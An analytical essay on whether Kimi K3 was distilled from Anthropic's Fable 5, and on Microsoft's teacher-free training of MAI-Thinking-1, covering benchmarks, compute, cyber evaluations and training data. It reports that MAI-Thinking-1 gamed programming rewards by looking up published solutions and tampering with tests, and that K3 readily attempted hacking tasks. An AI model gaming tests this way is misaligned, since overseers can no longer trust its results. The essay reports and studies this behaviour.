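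The order of Moonshot's post-training also limits how it could have used Fable. According to *Kimi K3* research notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot started with supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine specialists with reinforcement learning and combined them by on-policy distillation. Anything added during fine-tuning had to be ready before the other two stages began. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning alone took three weeks, so the schedule would have been tight if Moonshot had started by fine-tuning on Fable's answers. Moonshot could have used Fable later as a judge or to write tasks for the specialists to practise on. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to produce tasks for reinforcement learning.

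The on-policy distillation in K3's training doesn't support the officials' claim, because the teachers were Moonshot's own specialist models. Fable could not have served as a teacher for this method through a closed interface.

### When a model says it is Claude

Some people have tried to identify K3's teacher from what K3 says about itself. The AI Daily Brief reports that K3, when asked about the weather in New York, briefly identified itself as Claude. A student can learn its teacher's name from the teacher's text. For example, one model known to be distilled from R1 introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 before refusing a question.

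But a model can also learn the name from the web, because people post their conversations with assistants and developers collect those pages for pretraining. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data. Developers have to train a model to give its own name, as Dromedary's developers did with 910 short examples. When that training doesn't cover a situation, the model may give whatever name usually follows in similar text.

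Suppose that 80% of models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 40% of models trained only on recent web pages do so. Seeing a model call itself Claude would then double the odds that it was distilled from Claude, raising a 50% probability to about 67%. If the two rates were 80% and 75%, the observation would barely change the odds. Nobody has measured these rates for models like K3.

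How often K3 calls itself Claude would be more informative than a single anecdote, if somebody asked the same questions of models with similar web data and no suspected link to Claude. K3 could have learned the name Claude from web pages collected before June, but not the name Fable 5, so careless pretraining would be a poor explanation if K3 often called itself Fable 5. If K3 never gave either name, that would be weak evidence against distillation, because a distiller mostly sends useful tasks, which seldom make the teacher give its name, and can delete the name where it appears.

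### Moonshot's own work

K3's technical report says that changes to the architecture and training made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The figure is Moonshot's own, but improvements of this kind can't come from Claude's answers, which don't reveal how to build a more efficient network. Moonshot also did a lot of reinforcement learning. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the company ran agents in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where a model can safely use programs. If each sandbox held one attempt, K3 would have made nearly ten times as many attempts as R1-Zero.

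In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert concludes from the model's quality that distillation contributed to "a relatively small degree" at most. Quality alone doesn't show this, because heavy distillation might also produce a good model. His earlier argument, that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning from their own attempts, is stronger. But a developer can use outside answers and judges in that training too, so the contributions of distillation and reinforcement learning would be hard to separate even with access to Moonshot's records.

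Zvi takes a position between Lambert's and the agencies'. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's quality but clearly doesn't account for most of it. He notes that Moonshot would have reason to distill Claude even if it helped only slightly, so evidence that it did isn't evidence that distillation made K3 good. He also thinks Moonshot studies its rivals' outputs and copies their techniques, which lets it learn from a model without training on its text.

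### Where K3 matched Fable 5

K3 came close to the leading American models on many published tests, and it passed them on a few.

| Test | K3's result at release |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many skills) | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Front-end coding on Arena (blind votes) | First, ahead of both |
| AA-Briefcase (office work by agents) | Second, behind Fable 5 |
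| VoxelBench (visual reasoning) | Third, behind both |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | First |

The first result comes from Interconnects and the second from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The third comes from *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, and the other two come from *On Kimi K3*.

If Fable 5 was K3's teacher, K3 surpassed it at front-end coding, the part of programming that users see. Votes are weak evidence for that claim because appearance can sway voters, as it did with the student models of 2023. The legal result would be better evidence, but Zvi wanted someone to check it. K3's lead was large by one measure but only 94.6% to 93.6% by another.

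Moonshot claimed less for K3 than some headlines did. In the company's own results, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison (2026) in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the latter two in its announcement. Moonshot also ran every test at K3's highest effort setting, where K3 usually used far more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

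### Where it fell behind

The largest published gap is in hacking. In July the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together, and the table gives results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had been the strongest open model at hacking.

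| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it liked, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes don't name the American models beside these averages, so the numbers aren't scores for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tests, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability instead of willingness. They didn't need to do this for K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tests.

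The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also reports a gap in mathematics, and suggests that the weaknesses in mathematics and hacking could both be signs of distillation. A specific explanation for the hacking gap is that Fable 5 refuses cyber tasks, so a student trained on its answers would get few examples of them, though it could still learn related skills from Fable's ordinary code.

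That explanation doesn't cover the other subjects. K3 is also behind in mathematics, which Fable has no obvious reason to refuse. On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, Fable refused most of the requests, but *On Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus. K3 could hardly have learned this from a teacher that declined to answer, so it must have got the ability elsewhere, perhaps from another teacher or from Moonshot's own training.

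K3's readiness to attempt attacks also shows that if Fable was its teacher, K3 didn't inherit Fable's refusals. Anthropic predicted this in February, when it said illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep their safeguards. A developer that collected only Claude's successful work would have a dataset like the one that made the medical student model less safe. But a model that had never learned from Claude would behave the same way if its developer cared little about cyber misuse.

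### Distillation or less computing power

A model distilled from Fable 5 would probably score somewhat lower than Fable 5, but so would a model that Moonshot had trained independently with much less computing power. Lambert says the company has far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* guesses from Anthropic's prices that Opus 4.8 uses about 650 billion parameters per token, six times as many as K3. If the guess is right, training Opus 4.8 would have taken about 39 times as much computing power, because the computing needed grows with the square of a model's size when the training data grows in proportion to it. K3 also has many parameters that it doesn't use for a given token, and these make up for part of the difference.

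The two explanations are compatible. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to pay for another model's answers, because the teacher's operator supplies the computing power. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. Having less computing power could therefore have both led Moonshot to distil and kept K3 behind its teacher.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to judge K3's pretraining separately from how well the model does mathematics without writing out any working. He placed it about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. Zvi puts K3 as a whole about six months behind, which implies that post-training made up some of the difference. Either distillation or good reinforcement learning could have that effect.

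Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI tested it in November 2025, but it was still behind the leading American ones. *Import AI 465*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), reports that UK AISI measured a 6–10 month gap between open and closed models on narrow cyber skills through most of 2025, then a 4–7 month gap for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lambert thinks K3 reduced the overall gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

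An early, unofficial estimate of K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, falls exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If five weeks with Fable 5 had given K3 a large boost, its score should be above that line. But the agencies say that Chinese developers have distilled American models since late 2024, so the trend may already include gains from earlier distillation. The estimate is therefore evidence against a sudden gain from Fable 5, but it is consistent with smaller gains from distillation over years.

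Shared mistakes might distinguish the explanations better than scores do. Two strong models will give mostly the same right answers however they were trained, but they are less likely to give the same unusual wrong answer. If K3 repeated Fable's unusual errors much more often than similarly strong models did, and also matched Fable's errors more often than those of earlier Claude versions, less computing power would not explain the overlap.

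## MAI-Thinking-1 and ByteDance: developers that refused to distill

Kimi K3's scores can't show whether Moonshot distilled Claude, and a developer's claim that it distilled nobody is just as hard to check from outside. The developer can at least publish what it did instead, as Microsoft did in June 2026 for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about one trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company trained it without distilling any third-party model. Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft had done the opposite with Phi-4, training it largely on text written by other models.

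Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* accepts that distillation is faster but argues that a distilled model stays tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly made the same choice much earlier, when its founder banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. The reported ban is evidence of a policy, but it doesn't show what went into the company's models or how much the policy slowed them down. Microsoft's account is detailed enough to examine both questions.

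### Reasoning without a teacher's traces

Microsoft says MAI-Thinking-1's base model was not trained on reasoning traces, so it had to develop its reasoning through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. At the start, its only guidance was a short prompt describing an assistant that thinks before it answers. Microsoft copied that prompt from DeepSeek's paper on R1 and adapted DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, but did not use answers from DeepSeek's model.

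Microsoft collected more than 5 million questions in mathematics, science and engineering, each with a reference answer, and 160,000 programming problems with tests. The problems came from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and data vendors. Microsoft rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones because a model can guess the right option.

The model first attempted each problem 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeeded, it made a full set of 128, and Microsoft kept the problem only if the success rate on that set was between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time might pass the first check, which requires one success, but it has almost no chance of passing the second, which requires 13. The model therefore trained on problems that it could already solve fairly often, and harder ones became usable only as it improved.

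The reward also discouraged unnecessary length. For most of the training, Microsoft subtracted

0.25 × (success rate on the problem) × (answer length / maximum length).

An answer of half the maximum length lost 0.10 on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solved 10% of the time. This penalty discouraged long answers to easy problems while still allowing long reasoning on hard ones.

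Microsoft published extracts from MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning at different stages of training, including its attempts at an AIME problem that asks for the sum of three values. An early version guessed the values from numbers in the question and got 704. A later version derived four candidates, tested each one, discarded the one that broke a condition in the problem, and got the correct answer, 240. It had not learned this way of checking its work from an outside model.

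Training without a teacher also led the model to cheat on some programming tasks. Microsoft built these tasks from real changes to public code, starting with 102 million and ending with 265,617 that passed its checks. The model sometimes looked for the published solution online, searched the project's history for it, or tampered with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, removed later changes from the history and restored the test files before grading. These faults came from the reward, much as InstructGPT's hedging came from OpenAI's instructions to raters.

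### Microsoft's own models as teachers

Microsoft used only its own models as teachers for MAI-Thinking-1. Some early training runs collapsed because small numerical errors built up. Microsoft then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on reasoning traces the model had written before the collapse, and resumed reinforcement learning. It used the same method to transfer what one model had learned to a newer base model.

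About a million traces were enough for the copy to match its teacher. Traces with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, which Li and colleagues had also found with a much smaller student. Traces from several late stages of training worked better than traces from the last stage alone, probably because they were more varied.

Microsoft also trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the answers of all three. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning traces are so long. Microsoft reports that this imbalance did not harm the model's behaviour. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. This round had to include some mathematics and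 code, because without them the model's reasoning slowly got worse.

Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, points out that Microsoft's claim of no distillation is narrower than it sounds. It rules out other companies' models as teachers but allows self-distillation and synthetic training environments.

Other companies' models also helped select the data. A small Qwen3 model identified documents with similar meanings so that Microsoft could remove duplicates, and a larger one scored the quality of web pages about programming. Neither generated training text. The AI judges used in reinforcement learning matter more, because their scores directly changed the model's behaviour. Microsoft AI describes what these judges did but doesn't name the models used. If another company's model did any of the judging, that would count as distillation with the teacher as judge.

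### Manners, refusals and doubt

The helpfulness and safety specialist was trained on its own answers. Experts and data vendors wrote prompts, and Microsoft added conversations from its consumer assistant Copilot, after removing personal information and excluding users who had opted out. Annotators from several vendors rated competing answers from 1 to 5. A reward model, trained only on these human ratings, then estimated how likely each new answer was to deserve a 5.

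That reward model judged safety poorly. In an audit, it gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Averaging its score with a safety score could therefore have rewarded a harmful answer for being well written. Microsoft instead gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke the policy.

Microsoft divided sensitive prompts into harmful ones, which the model should fully or partially refuse, and borderline ones, which it should answer. A judge compared each response with the intended one and penalised the model for refusing too much or too little. Unlike the distillation loss in the lethal-dose example, this reward depends on whether the model should refuse the prompt.

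Microsoft treated uncertainty in a similar way. A judge sorted factual answers into five groups by whether they were right and how confident they sounded. Confident correct answers earned the most, confident errors cost the most, and declining to answer was neutral. Suppose a confident correct answer earns 1 point, a confident error costs 2 and declining earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer earns on average

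p − 2(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. If an error costs 1 point, the threshold falls to one half. The developer can therefore decide how sure the model should be before it answers, whereas a student that imitates a teacher starts with the teacher's threshold.

A written style guide called for a professional tone by default, few emojis, little preamble and no flattering introductions. The judges graded style on a scale from 0 to 2, because Microsoft found that finer scales and rubrics written for each prompt were easier for the model to exploit.

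### The bill for independence

Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Microsoft doesn't give the total GPU-hours, but they can be estimated. It lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, and says the run went at 90% of its ideal speed. If those 51 hours were the missing 10%, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, and used roughly 4.2 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on older, slower processors.

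The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors, 4,096 of which only generated attempts. One day of that job would take about 117,000 GPU-hours, 65 times as many as Qwen needed for the on-policy distillation of its 8-billion-parameter student. The models and processors differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough that a company with a deadline might prefer to distil.

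The cost of the human work is harder to estimate. Besides the raters and prompt writers, Microsoft used safety researchers and outside annotators to attack the model in more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the company hasn't published a full list of its datasets or data providers.

### How good the model was

MAI-Thinking-1 was strong in mathematics but trailed the leading models in science and programming. The other developers' scores below are self-reported.

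| Test (%) | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 93.1 | 95.6 | not given |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 82.4 | 89.9 | 92.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 87.7 | 83.3 | not given | not given |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real code) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 46.0 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 |

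DeepSeek V3.2 is the closest match to MAI-Thinking-1, which leads by 2 to 4 points on the first three tests and is level on the last two. V3.2 came out at the end of 2025, so Microsoft's first reasoning model was about half a year behind a leading open model on these tests. MAI-Thinking-1 scored low on Terminal-Bench partly because Microsoft had not trained it on tasks designed for terminal work.

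Microsoft also paid raters managed by the data company Surge AI to compare answers to 1,276 everyday tasks, none of which needed outside tools or a coding environment. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. Against the larger Claude Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% and lost 52%.

MAI-Thinking-1 narrowly beat Sonnet because raters preferred its concision, relevance, style and tone. They found no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or following instructions. The student models of 2023 also did better with human raters than on tests of knowledge. But MAI-Thinking-1 learned its style from Microsoft's own guide and ratings, which shows that a developer can teach a style that raters like without copying another model's.

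Training without a teacher didn't visibly make MAI-Thinking-1 less safe. In Microsoft's tests, the most elaborate jailbreaks succeeded 26.8% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 26.4% against Sonnet, even though Sonnet's figure included any filters that Anthropic applies around the model. Microsoft also found that MAI-Thinking-1 balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than Sonnet did in five of eight subject areas. Microsoft wrote the policy, prompts and grading method for that second test, so a good result partly shows that the model learned Microsoft's rules.

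These scores don't show how much the ban on distillation hurt the model's performance. Microsoft was training its first reasoning model, and inexperience or a smaller model could also explain the gap with GPT-5.4. To measure the ban's effect, Microsoft would have to train a second copy of the same base model on a strong outside teacher's answers.

### Does independence make a model easier to steer?

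The same experiment would test Microsoft's main argument, that imitation leaves a model less adaptable. Huang, in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, finds the argument plausible but says Microsoft asserts the benefit more than it measures it.

The published results are mixed. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69% on IFBench, compared with 50% for Sonnet in Microsoft's own tests. But Sonnet scored slightly higher on two other instruction-following tests, by 86% to 85% and 57% to 53%. None of these results shows whether training without a teacher affected the scores.

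Inkling, which began its post-training on answers from other developers' models, is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument. It outscored MAI-Thinking-1 by about 11 points on IFBench and about 3 points each on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond. This shows that a model can start by imitating others and still improve through long reinforcement learning. It doesn't prove that Inkling's approach is better, because each company ran its own tests and the base models were different.

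Microsoft's experience with its own traces offers some support for a weaker version of the claim. Using far more than a million traces brought little benefit and risked narrowing the range of answers the model would try when reinforcement learning resumed. Too much imitation can therefore limit later learning, but this would apply whether the teachers were Microsoft's own models or someone else's.

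### Rules of its own

In September 2026, Microsoft invited the public to comment on a code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The training methods for MAI-Thinking-1 already include several rules that Microsoft could set without first finding out what a teacher model did. Microsoft chose which sensitive questions the model should refuse fully, refuse partly or answer. The rules also require the model to acknowledge a person's distress without moralising, correct questions with false premises, and keep a professional tone unless the user asks for something more playful.

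A developer that distils can also write such rules, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, but it has to check whether its model has kept the teacher's habits, including any that the rules don't mention. Microsoft has fewer inherited habits to look for, and if the public objects to a rule, it can trace the behaviour to a policy, a judge's instructions or a set of ratings. It also avoids the contract problem that led Databricks to replace Dolly's training data.

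Microsoft has since claimed better results for more specialised models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026) says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. It also says that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task.

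By Microsoft's own figures, its coding model is cheap but slightly behind the best. If the cybersecurity claim holds, a Microsoft model has clearly passed a leading model, but only on one kind of task, and such scores can depend on how often each model refuses as well as on its skill. Both results are evidence about training without a teacher only if Microsoft trained these models under the same rule as MAI-Thinking-1.

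### Text that AI had already written

A developer that never queries a rival's model may still train on that model's answers, because people post them online. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees of its R1 paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. The web pages in Microsoft's training data ran up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

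Microsoft tried to remove this text. It used no model-written text of its own in pretraining and excluded Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. It scored other web pages with its own detector of AI-written text, inspected websites by hand, and dropped those with a lot of it. Filtering by website could still miss a generated article on a site written mostly by people.

Code is a larger gap. It made up 55% of the pretraining tokens, and most of it came from public GitHub projects up to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants. The filters Microsoft describes remove files that standard programming tools generate automatically, but they would not detect a function that a programmer had accepted from an AI assistant.

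Even a small share of AI-written text in such a large dataset is a large amount. MAI-Thinking-1's base model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. If AI models had written 0.5% of that text, it would have included 22.5 billion AI-written tokens, about five times as many as R1's students trained on.

The comparison exaggerates the likely influence of stray AI text. DeepSeek selected its samples for quality and trained the students on them last, whereas stray AI text is scattered throughout the base model's training data. Hidden preferences like the one for owls would be unlikely to transfer this way, but a familiar style or a stock refusal could.

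If raters prefer the way existing assistants write, later reinforcement learning could then make that style common, even though it is rare on the web. Microsoft also chose its mixture of pretraining data partly by testing how well trial models predicted conversations between people and earlier AI models. It kept those conversations out of the training data, but the test favoured mixtures that prepared a model to write like an assistant.

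A developer could estimate the effect by training two small models on the same kinds of sources, one with text from before ChatGPT's release and one with recent text, then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If only the model trained on recent text wrote or refused like existing assistants, that text would be the likely cause. The older text would be safer for a developer that wanted no teachers at all, but a model trained on it would know nothing of later events and would have seen far less modern code.
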